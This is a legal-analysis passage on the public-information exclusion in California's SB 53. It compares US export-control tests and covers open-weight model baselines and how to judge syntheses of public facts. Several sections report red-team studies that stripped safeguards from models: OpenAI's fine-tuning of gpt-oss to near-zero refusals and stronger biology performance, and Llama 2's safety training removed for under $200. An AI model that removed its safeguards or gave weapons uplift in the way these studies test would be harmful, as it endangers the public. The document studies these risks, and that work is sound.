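SB 53 does not define "publicly accessible". The closest worked-out model for its public-information exclusion is United States export law, which restricts who may receive technical knowledge about weapons and so has long needed a rule for knowledge that anyone can already look up. SB 53 does not require a court to follow that model.

The State Department administers the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (the arms regulations), which cover military items and related technical data. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the Export Administration Regulations (the dual-use regulations), which cover items with both civilian and military uses. Under both sets of regulations, telling a foreign national something in a California office can count as an export to that person's country (Bloomfield, Khawam and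 Schnabel, 2025, *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity*).

### The two American tests

If the government put tower clocks on an export control list, a clockmaker might need a licence to show her repair drawings to a visitor from abroad, unless the drawings were already public.

Under the arms regulations, her drawings are "technical data" if they contain information required for making or repairing the clock, among other activities. The definition, in § 120.33 of the Code of Federal Regulations, excludes general principles commonly taught in schools and universities, so she can explain how a pendulum works without first finding a published explanation. It also excludes information in the "public domain", which § 120.34 defines as information that is published and "generally accessible or available to the public" through one of eight channels.

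*§ 734.7 Published*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, defines "published" for the dual-use regulations as unclassified technology or software that someone has made available to the public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". The section introduces its list of channels with "such as", so the list is not exhaustive.

| How the drawings became available | Arms regulations: "public domain" | Dual-use regulations: "published" |
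|---|---|---|
| A book on sale in shops | Yes | Yes |
| A subscription that any individual can buy | Yes | Yes |
| A library open to the public | Yes | Yes |
| A patent | Yes | Outside the regulations under a separate exclusion |
| An open conference in the United States | Yes | Yes |
| An open conference abroad | Not listed | Yes |
| A free website | Not listed | Yes, with exceptions |
| A manuscript under review at a journal | Not listed | Yes, if the author intends it to become public |
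| Any other unlimited release | Only after government approval | Yes |

The omission of websites from the ITAR definition of "public domain" has caused trouble for years. According to Export Law Blog, the State Department once held that pictures on the internet were not in the public domain because the definition did not mention the internet. The blog pointed out that the definition does mention libraries, and that nearly every American library has internet terminals. The department later proposed adding open websites to the list, but the current text still omits them. The University of Washington's *Public Domain (ITAR)*, a guide for its researchers, sensibly includes websites without access controls, but the guide does not change the federal regulation.

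Neither test limits how long a search may take. A single copy of the drawings in a public library seems to be enough to make them public, even if nobody would think to look there.

Most other countries with export controls use a rule close to the American dual-use test. The Wassenaar Arrangement, through which more than 40 states coordinate their control lists, exempts basic scientific research and technology "in the public domain", which it defines as technology made available without restrictions on passing it on. A note adds that copyright does not count as such a restriction; otherwise, almost no modern textbook would qualify. The European Union repeats the definition and the note in its own dual-use list.

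### Prior approval and unlawful release

Neither American definition specifies whether controlled information becomes public when someone publishes it without permission. The arms regulations make approval a condition of one channel, public release "in any form". The entries for bookshops and libraries do not mention approval, so the clockmaker could argue that her drawings became public when her book reached the shelves. The State Department has taken the view that an author needs authorisation before first releasing technical data. In 2015 it proposed adding to the definition that data released without authorisation is not in the public domain, but it never adopted that text.

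*Licenses for the Export of Technical Data and Classified Defense Articles*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, also requires no licence for data that the responsible department has approved for public release, even if nobody has published it yet.

The dual-use definition requires no approval, but it covers only "unclassified" technology. A leaked classified document therefore does not become "published" even if hundreds of websites copy it. Neither set of regulations would be much help to a developer who wanted to rely on a leak under SB 53.

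### Research that nobody has read yet

The dual-use regulations also exclude the results of "fundamental research", which is their largest departure from the ordinary meaning of "public". BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* defines this as research in science, engineering or mathematics whose results researchers ordinarily publish and share broadly. The researchers must intend to publish and must not have accepted restrictions for commercial or national security reasons. A sponsor can check a draft for its own confidential information without affecting the exclusion. If the researchers decide to keep a result secret, the result becomes subject to the regulations.

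Research intended for publication counts as public even if no journal accepts it, according to BIS's *Deemed Exports FAQs*. A manuscript is "published" once its author submits it to a journal's editors or reviewers, intending it to become public if they accept it. A study of clock escapements could therefore be "published" when only its author and two reviewers have read it.

The arms regulations have a narrower provision for fundamental research, which covers only work at accredited universities in the United States. BIS's 2015 proposal, *Revisions to Definitions in the Export Administration Regulations*, explains that the two agencies wanted to align their terms without making them identical. One remaining difference is that a company laboratory can do fundamental research under the dual-use rules but cannot use the arms regulations' provision for universities.

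### Defense Distributed and the printable gun files

The longest dispute over whether posting something online makes it public concerned files for 3D printing a plastic pistol, which Defense Distributed, a Texas organisation founded by Cody Wilson, posted in May 2013. People downloaded the files about 100,000 times within days, before the State Department told the organisation to remove them while the department decided whether they were controlled technical data. Defense Distributed complied, but other websites kept copies.

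The organisation sued in 2015, arguing among other things that the department was imposing a prior restraint, a requirement to get the government's permission before speaking. A federal trial judge refused to suspend the department's rules during the lawsuit. In *Defense Distributed v. U.S. Department of State* (2016), the Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit upheld that refusal two to one. The majority compared the harm each side might suffer and reasoned that any files posted during the case would stay online permanently, even if the government eventually won. It did not decide who was right about the law. The dissenting judge would have addressed the constitutional question and thought Defense Distributed likely to succeed.

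In 2018 the State Department changed its position and agreed in a settlement to let the organisation publish. Several states, led by Washington, sued to stop this. A federal judge in Seattle blocked the change and set it aside in 2019, partly because the department had not adequately explained its reversal.

The government then moved many common firearms from the State Department's list to the Commerce Department's. Under the ordinary dual-use test, any gun file on an open website would have counted as published and escaped control. To prevent this, a paragraph added to § 734.7 in January 2020 keeps files for producing certain firearms, or their frames or receivers, subject to the regulations if someone posts them online in a form ready for a 3D printer or a computer-controlled machine tool. Washington and other states challenged the transfer too, but in 2021 the Court of Appeals for the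 Ninth Circuit lifted an injunction against it because Congress had barred courts from reviewing the decision.

None of these rulings settled whether posting the files had made them public. The 2020 paragraph removed the need to answer that question for those files by keeping them controlled even when anyone can download them. SB 53 has no such override, so a file on an open website can be publicly accessible even if the Commerce Department controls it.

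The paragraph is more useful on the question of form, because it covers a file that a machine can run but not a drawing of the same part in a magazine. The dual-use regulations make a similar distinction for encryption. They do not cover a printed book of encryption source code, but they do cover the same code in electronic form. A reader could type the code in from the book, so the distinction depends on the work that the electronic form saves. If a chatbot turns a magazine's drawing of a clock gear into a file that a milling machine can run, these rules support treating the file as different in form from the drawing, even though the gear's shape is the same.

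### The January 2025 rule on model weights

In January 2025, under President Biden, BIS issued a rule that would have added an entry to the dual-use list for the weights, or trained parameters, of certain advanced closed-weight AI models. The entry started at 10^26 training operations, the figure SB 53 also uses. The rule did not control models whose weights were freely available to the public, according to Akin Gump's *BIS Issues New Framework for AI Diffusion*.

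Published models also affected which unpublished models the rule controlled. As ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* explains, the rule did not control any model that took fewer operations to train than the most advanced published model. Suppose a company kept secret a model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations, which was above the starting threshold. If another company then published the weights of a model trained with 5 × 10^26, the rule would no longer have controlled the secret model.

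That baseline moves, so one company's release can relax the rules for everyone. This makes some sense in export law, because a licence achieves little if a foreign buyer can download something better. But training compute is a rough measure of capability, and a smaller secret model might be better at a particular dangerous task than the larger published one.

The rule never had any practical effect on model weights. BIS announced in May 2025 that it was withdrawing the rule, but did not remove the text until *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which also confirms that nobody had enforced it. The removal took effect on 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule is therefore no guide to current export law. It also concerned whether a model was public, whereas SB 53 concerns whether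 the information in a model's answers is public. Whether answers from a downloadable model could count as a public source under SB 53 is a separate question.

### Whether a chatbot's answer counts as published

Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* argues that an AI answer built from public sources can be controlled technical data, because the definitions depend on what the information is for, not on who or what produced it. Many answers only repeat public material and are exempt, but the article gives three reasons why others may not be.

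First, a model can combine scattered facts into guidance that no source contains, so the guidance was never published. Bloomfield and colleagues make the same point about models trained entirely on public data. Second, the training data may not have reached the public through a channel that the regulations recognise, especially under the arms regulations, which recognise only a closed list of channels. Third, even if a model is open to everyone, its reply to a particular prompt goes to one person, so it is not an unlimited publication.

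The third reason is the strongest because it follows directly from both definitions. But it doesn't apply if the reply repeats a page from a library book, because the book makes that information public even when the model delivers it privately. The first reason is less certain because neither definition covers whether arranging published facts creates unpublished information. Older law on secrets assembled from public material is more directly relevant to that question.

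The Law Reform Institute tested models from four leading American developers with the help of a specialist who had classified items for the State Department. Every model produced information that would probably count as controlled technical data in at least one category of military item. The testers used plain questions and did not try to defeat the models' safeguards. But they did not build anything to check whether the answers were accurate, and their conclusion that the information was probably controlled was their expert's opinion, not a government ruling. Just Security found that neither agency had issued authoritative guidance on AI outputs.

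Commerce told Anthropic by letter on 12 June 2026 to deny foreign nationals access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic withdrew them for everyone. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* questions whether using a model exports anything, since the user never sees its weights or source code. The essay also reports law professor Alan Rozenshtein's theory that each answer could itself be controlled technology, which would avoid this problem. Commerce's letter covered the models as a whole and did not rely on that theory or identify any particular information in their answers.

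The same essay suggests that Anthropic could have relied on § 734.7 as an exception for widely disseminated software. That seems doubtful, because many people could use the models but Anthropic had not given them the software or allowed them to pass it on. The company no longer needed an exception after Commerce dropped the licence requirement on 30 June, as Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reports.

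### Comparison with SB 53

| Point | Arms regulations | Dual-use regulations | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the rule covers | Technical data about listed military items | Technology and software for dual-use items | Risk from information that a frontier model outputs |
| Form | No general test of similarity | No general test, but special rules for encryption code and machine-ready gun files | "Substantially similar form" |
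| Source | Eight listed channels | Any channel without restrictions on passing the information on | Any source except a foundation model |
| Government approval | Required for release outside the other listed channels | Not required | Not mentioned |
| Timing | Published, or fundamental research of a kind ordinarily published | Includes submitted manuscripts and research intended for publication | The information "is" publicly accessible |
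| Burden of proof | Not stated in the definition | Not stated in the definition | Not stated in the exclusion |
| Effect of being public | No licence needed | Outside the regulations | The risk is not a catastrophic risk |

Export control law and SB 53 differ most in what they control. According to SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, export control lists identify items by specific technical specifications. An exporter can therefore check whether a particular drawing concerns a listed item. SB 53 has no list, so a developer has to consider everything its model might tell anyone.

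Neither export control law nor SB 53 makes it clear who must prove that information is public. Exporters usually decide for themselves, but they can ask BIS or the State Department for a ruling if they are unsure. SB 53 has no equivalent procedure, but it protects a developer's statement about catastrophic risk if the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable under the circumstances. By contrast, Just Security describes civil liability for export violations as strict, meaning an exporter can be liable without intending to break the rules.

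### Which lessons carry over

Both sets of regulations treat information as public if any individual can buy a subscription to it. This rule also works well for SB 53, where it supports counting an ordinary paywalled journal as public but not a manual sold only to licensed professionals.

Export law also separates information from help. The dual-use regulations cover Americans' support for chemical, biological or nuclear weapons work, as well as the technology they might export. Bloomfield and colleagues describe the rule as prohibiting any service that a person knows "may assist or benefit" the making of biological weapons. Someone who coached a weapon-maker could not defend themselves by showing that they used only library books. The State Department's advisory group on defence trade complained of a similar position under the arms regulations, where instruction based on public-domain data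 could still be a controlled "defense service" (DTAG 2012). The group thought this defeated the purpose of the public-domain exclusion. Export law therefore shows that regulators can treat assistance and information differently without contradiction, as SB 53's wording appears to do.

Some parts of the export definitions should not carry over to SB 53. One is the condition that readers be free to share the information. If a manufacturer gives its manual to anyone who registers and promises not to share it, the manual fails the dual-use test. But the public can still get it, and SB 53 requires nothing more on that point. Another is the rule that treats some research as published before the public can read it. A manuscript under review is "published" for an exporter, but a weapon-maker cannot read it, so it should not count under SB 53.

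Export control law does not limit how much searching it can take to find a public source, and whether SB 53 should do the same is harder to judge. A developer could argue that if one library copy is enough for the federal government, it should be enough for California. But there is less reason to read SB 53's exclusion generously when a source is very hard to find. The broad definition of "public" in the export exclusions helps protect research and public discussion from licensing, and SB 53 does not require anyone to get permission before speaking. An exporter who wrongly treats an obscure thesis as non-public may suppress a lawful publication, while a developer who makes the same mistake has to assess a risk it could have left out.

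Export law also has separate "foreign availability" provisions, under which BIS can remove or change a control on a particular item if comparable items are available abroad. An exporter cannot declare its own drawings "published" just because a foreign company sells equally good ones. SB 53 has no equivalent procedure, which is another reason for a developer not to treat a rival's product as public information.

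Finally, an evaluator may have to comply with export law while applying SB 53. Confidential test results are generally neither "published" nor in the "public domain", so sharing a model's answers about weapons with a foreign colleague could require a licence, even if both people work in the same building. Bloomfield and colleagues report that OpenAI asked the White House in October 2025 for general permission to carry out such tests. They also note that the dual-use rules allow some sharing of biological information with nationals of allied countries without a licence, but that the arms regulations allow almost no such sharing. A developer should therefore check each evaluator's nationality and the likely classification of the answers before testing starts.

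## Whether open-weight models and AI-written text count as public sources

SB 53's public-information exclusion requires a source "other than a foundation model", so an answer from a downloadable AI model does not count, even if anyone can run that model for free. If a chatbot gives the same explanation as an open-weight model, word for word, the chatbot's developer still can't use the exclusion unless the explanation is also in a book, on a web page or in some other source that is not a foundation model.

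The size of the downloadable model makes no difference, because the AGORA text of the Act uses the figure of 10^26 operations only to define a frontier model. The model's files contain numbers, and nobody can read instructions for repairing a clock in them. The explanation appears only when someone runs the model, which weakens any argument a developer might make that the source is the website hosting the files.

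SB 1047 would have treated smaller models differently from SB 53, because it barred only covered models and their derivatives as sources. One example is gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that OpenAI released in August 2025. Its training took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). At 10^15 operations a second, roughly the chip's top speed for the arithmetic commonly used in training, that is about 7.6 × 10^24 operations, less than a tenth of the threshold. A developer could therefore have cited an answer from gpt-oss-120b under SB 1047, provided an ordinary person could reasonably have got it, but cannot do so under SB 53.

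This closes a large gap in SB 1047. Small models are often good at explaining published material, so a developer could have argued that these models had already made most published science accessible to ordinary people. The exclusion would then have covered nearly everything except new discoveries. In SB 53's findings, legislators also wrote that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future, which suggests that they did not regard smaller models as harmless.

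### Text that a model wrote and someone published

The Act does not specify whether "source" means the place where a reader gets the information or whatever produced it. The distinction matters a great deal for a web page that a model wrote, though rarely for an ordinary library book.

The wording slightly favours reading "source" as the place where people find information, rather than whoever or whatever wrote it. People get information "from" a website, and once the page is up they can read it without using a model. This reading is also easier to apply, because an evaluator often cannot tell who or what wrote a page.

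The legislative history favours looking at what produced the text, because the Assembly committee was worried in 2024 about online information that came from another AI. If the text's origin didn't matter, a developer could have its model write the information, publish it and claim the exclusion the same day.

But a strict rule about origins would exclude too much. It could disqualify a book because the author used a model to translate a paragraph, and as more authors write with AI, the sources that still qualify would increasingly be old texts. A workable compromise is to count information if someone independent of the developer checked it and published it as their own work. The Act contains no such test, so the last column of this table is a cautious practice, not a legal requirement.

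| Text | Where the reader gets it | What produced it | Cautious treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| A search engine's AI summary | A foundation model | A foundation model | Does not count, though the linked pages may |
| A web page that a model wrote and nobody checked | A website | A foundation model | Do not rely on it alone |
| A person's repost of an AI answer | A forum | A foundation model | Do not rely on it alone |
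| A clockmaker's post correcting an AI answer after trying it | A forum | A person and a foundation model | Counts for what the clockmaker confirmed |
| A textbook drafted with AI and checked by its author | A book | A person and a foundation model | Counts |

The AI summary is the easiest case because a model writes it, usually at the moment of the search. The summary may have combined information from several pages, so the evaluator has to open the pages beneath it and check whether they contain the same information.

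An AI-written answer reposted on a forum is harder to classify. Reposting adds no human knowledge, but thousands of people may read the post over several years, and it would be strange to call the information inaccessible to them. A developer whose only source is a repost can arguably claim that the information was publicly accessible, but it should disclose that the claim depends on a repost.

The textbook counts because its author decided what was correct and would be held responsible for mistakes. If a publisher prints a model's draft without anyone checking it, the book deserves no more weight than the unchecked web page.

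Evaluators can avoid much of this difficulty by looking for an older source. A general-purpose model is very unlikely to have written text that dates from before 2020, the year GPT-3 came out. For newer text, the evaluator should record the date, the author, if any, and whether the page appeared after the developer's model became available. The developer should also confirm that its staff did not create the page, since a company that planted its own source would struggle to rely on SB 53's protection for good-faith statements.

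### Narrow biological models

Narrow AI, such as a program that only identifies clock parts from photographs, can still count as a source. Biology has many specialised systems, some of them free to download. AlphaFold 3 predicts the shapes of proteins and how they fit together with other molecules. NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, reports that an open-source competitor, Boltz-1, came out six months later. Both produce a narrow kind of output, so they probably fall outside the definition of a foundation model.

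It is less clear whether Evo, a DNA model from the Arc Institute, counts as a foundation model. Its makers described their work as "DNA foundation modeling", but the Act's three conditions matter more than the label. Evo learned from the DNA of many organisms, which is broad for biology but narrow compared with the whole internet. It also seems adaptable. According to a comment quoted in *Public Safety*, part of a 2024 report by the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration, someone had fine-tuned Evo on new biological data less than a month after its release. Evo's weakest claim is to generality of output, since it produces sequences and cannot explain a procedure or answer a question about one. A developer could reasonably argue that Evo is not a foundation model, but should not rest an important conclusion on that argument alone.

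Even if a narrow model qualifies as a source, the information it could produce may not be "publicly accessible" until someone runs it. The free clock-parts program could identify any wheel, but it has not identified a particular one until someone gives it a photograph. This objection seems too strict for a simple task. Anyone can multiply two numbers on a calculator, so few people would call the answer inaccessible just because nobody has calculated it yet. The objection is much stronger if only a specialist could choose the right input and judge the result.

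A frontier model may supply that expertise. In April 2026 SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests AI models for biological risks, assessed versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 before release. One of its tests has nine tasks in which a language model plans a protein-design project, chooses specialised tools, runs one and ranks the results of another. GPT-5.5 performed about as well as other frontier models once SecureBio allowed for refusals, although it refused so often that SecureBio drew only limited conclusions. The specialised tools do not provide this guidance, so their free availability accounts for only part of the help. SB 53's separate exclusion for a model combined with other software doesn't apply either if the guidance contributed materially to the harm.

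### Whether open models return through causation

A developer that cannot cite an open-weight model as a public source may instead argue that its own chatbot did not "materially contribute," because the open-weight model would have helped the beginner just as much.

There is a reasonable case for including open-weight models in the counterfactual baseline. The Act rules out foundation models as sources only in its public-information exclusion, and it does not forbid evidence about them elsewhere. A but-for test depends on what would have happened without the new model. An open-weight model is also a more dependable alternative than a competitor's chatbot, which the competitor could withdraw or restrict. People keep the open-weight copies they have downloaded and can remove the safeguards.

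The first opposing argument, which also counts against the comparative reading, is that the limits on public sources would achieve little if every disqualified model could still be counted under "materially contribute". The result would also be circular, as under Meta's test, because companies with equally capable free models could each cite the others' models. And under the substantial-factor test, a free model that nobody used would not count, just as the manual left on the library shelf would not.

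The sounder answer is that an open-weight model, like a competitor's chatbot, matters only to the extent that people would really have used it instead. The share who would have done so can make a large difference. In the invented figures used earlier to compare baselines, 40 of 100 beginners succeeded with the new chatbot, 38 with a competitor's and 10 with only a library. Suppose the 38 succeeded with a free open-weight model instead of a competitor's chatbot, and let *p* be the share of beginners who would have used that model if the new chatbot did not exist. The rest would have used the library.

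Successes without the new chatbot = 38*p* + 10(1 − *p*) = 10 + 28*p*

Successes the new chatbot adds = 40 − (10 + 28*p*) = 30 − 28*p*

The new chatbot adds 2 successes if everyone would have switched to the free model and 16 if half would have. The figure falls below 5 only if at least about nine in ten would have switched. A developer that reports only the figure of 2 is assuming that everyone would have switched (*p* = 1).

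Hardware affects that share. OpenAI designed gpt-oss-120b to fit on a single, expensive processor with 80 gigabytes of memory, while the smaller gpt-oss-20b can run on a system with 16 gigabytes. Some people will rent a processor or use a hosted copy, and others will not know that the model exists. A developer should justify its estimate of *p* for the kind of attacker it is assessing, since a well-funded group and a lone beginner may behave differently.

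### The dispute over counting available models

In 2024, including open-weight models in a baseline made little practical difference, because they seemed to add little to what was already on the internet. NTIA assessed their marginal risk that year and concluded that no model then available, open or closed, offered uplift on CBRN tasks over internet sources, though it noted AlphaFold as a possible counterexample.

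NTIA did not expect this to last, because it thought future models might pose risks by synthesising information, especially if their developers trained them on confidential or carefully selected data or greatly improved their reasoning. It also warned that nobody can feasibly reverse the release of a model's weights. In one experiment it cited, researchers removed the safety training from a version of Meta's Llama 2 for less than $200 while keeping its performance. Later trials have found that novices do better on difficult written biology questions with AI than with the internet alone, so the choice of baseline now affects the assessment of a model's assistance.

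Nearly everyone in this dispute accepts some form of comparison. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour et al., 2025) advises developers to identify increases in risk by comparing them with "appropriate base cases". The disagreement is over whether an appropriate base case can include existing open-weight models.

Those who would count open-weight models as public sources argue that excluding them misstates real-world risk. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* similarly concludes that even the strongest safeguards on closed models offer little practical security if capable, permissive open models are freely available. In the September 2026 article *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety*, Hall also sees the popularity of Chinese open-weight models as exposing the limits of safeguards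 that developers control. On this view, a company that reports a large contribution from its own model draws attention to the wrong problem.

The reply is that developers can then use each release to justify the next, so the standard drifts as the baseline moves. Open weights make this worse because a developer cannot recall the copies, so withdrawing the model would not correct an earlier mistake.

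For SB 53, the argument for leaving open models out of the exclusion is stronger than the argument for including them. The Act doesn't ban releases, so the main burden of leaving them out is that a developer must assess and describe a risk that other models also pose. The developer can explain in the same report that a free model gives similar help, and readers can decide how much that matters. The argument for including open models would be stronger under a law that could keep a model off the market, because such a law might impose a large burden for a small reduction in risk.

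### OpenAI's study of gpt-oss

OpenAI's study for the release of gpt-oss shows in detail how a company can use open-weight models as a baseline. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tried to find out how dangerous gpt-oss-120b could become if someone modified it for misuse. They put more emphasis than OpenAI had in previous releases on how much the model added to existing technology, because a developer can do little to limit harm once the weights are public.

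They imagined an attacker with strong technical skills and at least a million dollars for computing, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch. They then trained the model further, as such an attacker might. One part of the training rewarded it for complying with unsafe requests, which brought refusals close to zero. The other part aimed to improve its performance in biology, using specialist data and practice with a web browser. They ran a separate version of the experiment for cybersecurity.

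The team compared the modified model with three open-weight models from Chinese developers: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking. They also compared it with a version of OpenAI's closed o3 model that did not refuse requests. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below its "High" threshold for biological risk. Three of the biology tests had these expert scores for comparison:

| Test | Expert score | AI models tested |
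|---|---|---|
| Practical knowledge that is hard to find in print | 63% for an expert at the 80th percentile; 80% for the experts' most common answers | All above 63%, none above 80% |
| Finding errors in published laboratory protocols | 42% for the median expert; 54% for the experts' consensus | All below 42% |
| Finding errors in unpublished protocols | 36.4% for an expert at the 80th percentile | All below 36.4% |

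The modified gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on the test of practical knowledge but scored lower on the other internal biology tests. It was about level with the open model Kimi K2 on practical knowledge, slightly ahead of DeepSeek on published protocols, and clearly ahead of all the open models on unpublished ones. On four outside tests that the team ran with SecureBio, it averaged about 3 to 5 points more than DeepSeek with a browser. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add a small amount of biological capability but would not significantly advance the frontier.

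The comparison was uneven because the team did not give the other open models the same extra training. This probably made gpt-oss look like a bigger advance than it was, so the unevenness does not undermine a finding that the advance was small. The study's limits matter more for judging absolute risk, because the training data were small in scale, the tools were basic, and most tests used harmless tasks as substitutes for dangerous ones. A better-equipped attacker might have got more out of the model.

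The baseline also changed during OpenAI's evaluation. At first the company mainly compared gpt-oss with DeepSeek R1-0528, and SecureBio found that the modified gpt-oss generally did better than an unmodified DeepSeek. Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2 came out partway through the process. OpenAI added them to the comparison and reported that they were capable enough that gpt-oss did not significantly advance the state of the art. Other companies' releases had reduced the marginal risk of gpt-oss.

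Outside reviewers made 22 recommendations about the method, and OpenAI acted on 11. METR (2025), a nonprofit evaluator, made 17 of them, and OpenAI adopted 9 of those. METR's main remaining concern was that OpenAI had not published clear criteria for deciding when a model reaches High capability. OpenAI replied that it had set thresholds in advance, but it did not share them. METR's review did not cover whether OpenAI should release the weights. OpenAI had to approve METR's account before publication.

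Wallace and colleagues cautioned that developers should also consider absolute risk, because a series of open releases could drift to high or critical levels without any single large step. Gpt-oss has since become part of another developer's baseline. In the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), Meta compared one of its open models with gpt-oss-120b, Qwen3-Coder and Llama 4 Maverick on chemical and biological tests. Its model scored at or below their level, and Meta concluded that an open release was unlikely to add to the risk of catastrophe. This shows how quickly a release that one company justified by comparison can help to justify the next, although Meta's release did not raise the frontier and so is not an example of harmful drift.

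### Open-weight models in 2026

Open-weight models still lag behind the best closed ones, but the size of the gap depends on the measure. Epoch AI, a research group, found an average gap of four months between January and May 2026 on an index that combines many benchmarks. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 benchmarks and found a gap of 4 to 6 months on those with public data, but 8 to 10 months on private ones. This may be because developers have tuned open models, deliberately or not, to the public questions. A company that uses public benchmarks to show that an open model is as good as its own may therefore overestimate the open model.

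None of those figures isolates biology, and neither do the UK AI Security Institute's cybersecurity results. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that recent open models matched closed ones released 4 to 7 months earlier. The gap had been 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.

The version of GPT-5.5, a closed model, that SecureBio assessed in April 2026 exceeded all the expert scores on SecureBio's four tests of biological knowledge. If open models trail by four to ten months in biology too, one would reach the same scores between August 2026 and February 2027. This projection relies on general and public benchmarks, and high scores on written tests do not show that a model can guide someone through laboratory work. *BioTIER* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 remained below Anthropic's threshold for helping experts with new biological weapons, and that Google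 DeepMind's Gemini 3 Pro had reached an early-warning level for CBRN risks but not the critical one.

The evidence on safeguards is more direct. SecureBio tested 52 models on 398 questions that it thought models should refuse to answer for the general public, along with 144 harmless ones. The most cautious model refused almost all the dangerous questions, but the best open-weight model refused fewer than half. These results do not measure how useful the help was, since a model may answer badly. OpenAI's extra training nearly eliminated refusals in gpt-oss, so refusal rates are also a poor guide to what an open model can be made to do.

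A developer that wants to cite an open-weight model to argue that its own model does not "materially contribute" to a harm should therefore test both models on the same tasks, with the open-weight model's refusals removed. It should give both models the same tools and enough further training to show what each can do. It should also date the comparison, because an open-weight model that is clearly weaker in March may have a successor that matches the developer's model by September.

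## Deciding whether a synthesis of public facts is in substantially similar form

A developer relying on SB 53's public-information exclusion will mostly cite books, articles and web pages, but one chatbot answer may draw on dozens of them. Every fact in the answer can be public even though nobody has published the answer itself. Whether the exclusion then applies depends on the phrase "substantially similar form". The Act does not define that phrase, "information" or "source".

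Suppose again that restarting the stopped tower clock is the catastrophe. Six articles, scattered across forty years of trade journals in the public library, each describe one step of the repair, and a chatbot combines them into a single plan. On a *separate-facts reading* of the clause, the exclusion covers the plan because each step is public. On a *whole-answer reading*, the exclusion applies only if the developer can point to a public source that resembles the whole plan.

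### The case for checking each fact separately

The exclusion covers risk from "information", and a single fact is information. Six public facts are each still public when they appear together on one page. The Legislature could have required a similar public answer, document or set of instructions, but it chose a broader word.

A developer can argue that six articles together are enough, even though the words "a source" seem to require a single source for everything. The main part of SB 53 is in California's Business and Professions Code, which has a general rule, enacted in 1937, that the singular includes the plural (Justia, *CA Bus & Prof Code § 16*, 2016; Counsel Stack, *California Statutes*, 2026). The whistleblower version of the definition is in the Labor Code, so this rule does not govern it directly, but a court would have little reason to count sources differently there.

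"Form" still has a purpose on this reading, because a fact can be public in a vaguer form than the one the model gives. If a journal mentions only "a heavy pendulum" and the model gives a weight in kilograms, the journal's version is not substantially similar. Neither is a point on a blurred graph, if the model gives the figure itself. "Substantially" allows for rewording. Without that allowance, the exclusion would cover little more than quotations.

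Checking for individual facts is also more practical, because two evaluators who check a library for six facts will usually agree on what they find. They are much less likely to agree on whether the library contains the equivalent of a long conversation.

Lawyers sometimes summarise the clause without mentioning the form of the information. Two law firms do this with New York's RAISE Act, which has the same wording. Davis Polk describes the exclusion as covering information that is "otherwise publicly accessible", and Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* also leaves form out. These are short summaries for clients, so they show only that lawyers easily arrive at the separate-facts reading. *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does* keeps the words about form but misdescribes the other source as one "without a frontier model", when SB 53 rules out every foundation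 model.

### The case for comparing the whole answer

To count as public under SB 53, information must be publicly accessible in a substantially similar form. The June 2024 version of SB 1047 required only that it be "otherwise publicly accessible", so information scattered across six articles would have qualified.

In ordinary speech, the form of information includes its arrangement. A telephone directory sorted by name and one sorted by number have identical entries, but only the one sorted by number lets someone identify an unknown caller in seconds. Completeness also matters, because a person with only five of a procedure's six steps can't finish it.

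Even if the rule about singular and plural lets a developer read "a source" as "sources", the information must still be accessible from those sources in a form substantially similar to the model's. A developer could count six articles in six volumes as sources, but the articles would still not be in the form of a plan.

The legislative analyses also favour the whole-answer reading. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection and the California Legislature's floor analysis both describe a comparison with "a publicly available source". On biological risk, the committee wrote that language models had sped up research by "synthesizing expertise from different fields and disseminating it in an accessible format", and that the same ability could serve destructive ends. Its example was a classroom exercise at MIT in which students used several chatbots and within an hour had guidance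 on several stages of a biological attack. The committee did not discuss how much of that guidance was already in print. On the separate-facts reading, the exclusion would cover all of the guidance if each part was already in print. The California Privacy Protection Agency (2026) has noticed a similar problem with personal data, where data brokers build detailed profiles from information classed as publicly available.

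Selection and order can also be treated as information in their own right. Suppose the library has 200 articles about tower clocks and the repair needs six of them in the right order. The number of possible ordered lists is

200 × 199 × 198 × 197 × 196 × 195 ≈ 59 trillion.

This greatly overstates the difficulty, because nobody chooses articles at random and the titles alone would rule out most of them. But the chatbot has clearly given the user information that is not in the 200 articles.

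The choice and order of the steps are a problem for the separate-facts reading, even if we accept its premises. If they are information, they need a public source like any other fact. If they are not, they look like assistance, which the exclusion does not mention.

The whole-answer reading also has a serious weakness. Hardly any public page will match a long answer in every detail, so a strict version would leave the exclusion with almost nothing to cover. "Substantially" must therefore allow some differences. A reasonable test is how much work a person with the public sources at hand would still have to do to produce the model's answer. The form is substantially similar if the remaining work is clerical, and different if it requires specialist skill. The Act contains no such test, but federal export rules on encryption code and gun files make a comparable distinction based on how much work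 a ready-made file saves.

With that allowance, the whole-answer reading is better because it gives "form" its usual meaning and fits the committee's explanation of why frontier models are dangerous. A court could still prefer the separate-facts reading because of the word "information", so a developer whose conclusion depends on which reading applies should not treat the question as settled.

### Eight kinds of answer

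The two readings disagree about fewer answers than one might expect. In this table, the tower clock is also missing its pendulum, and the chatbot does progressively more for the user.

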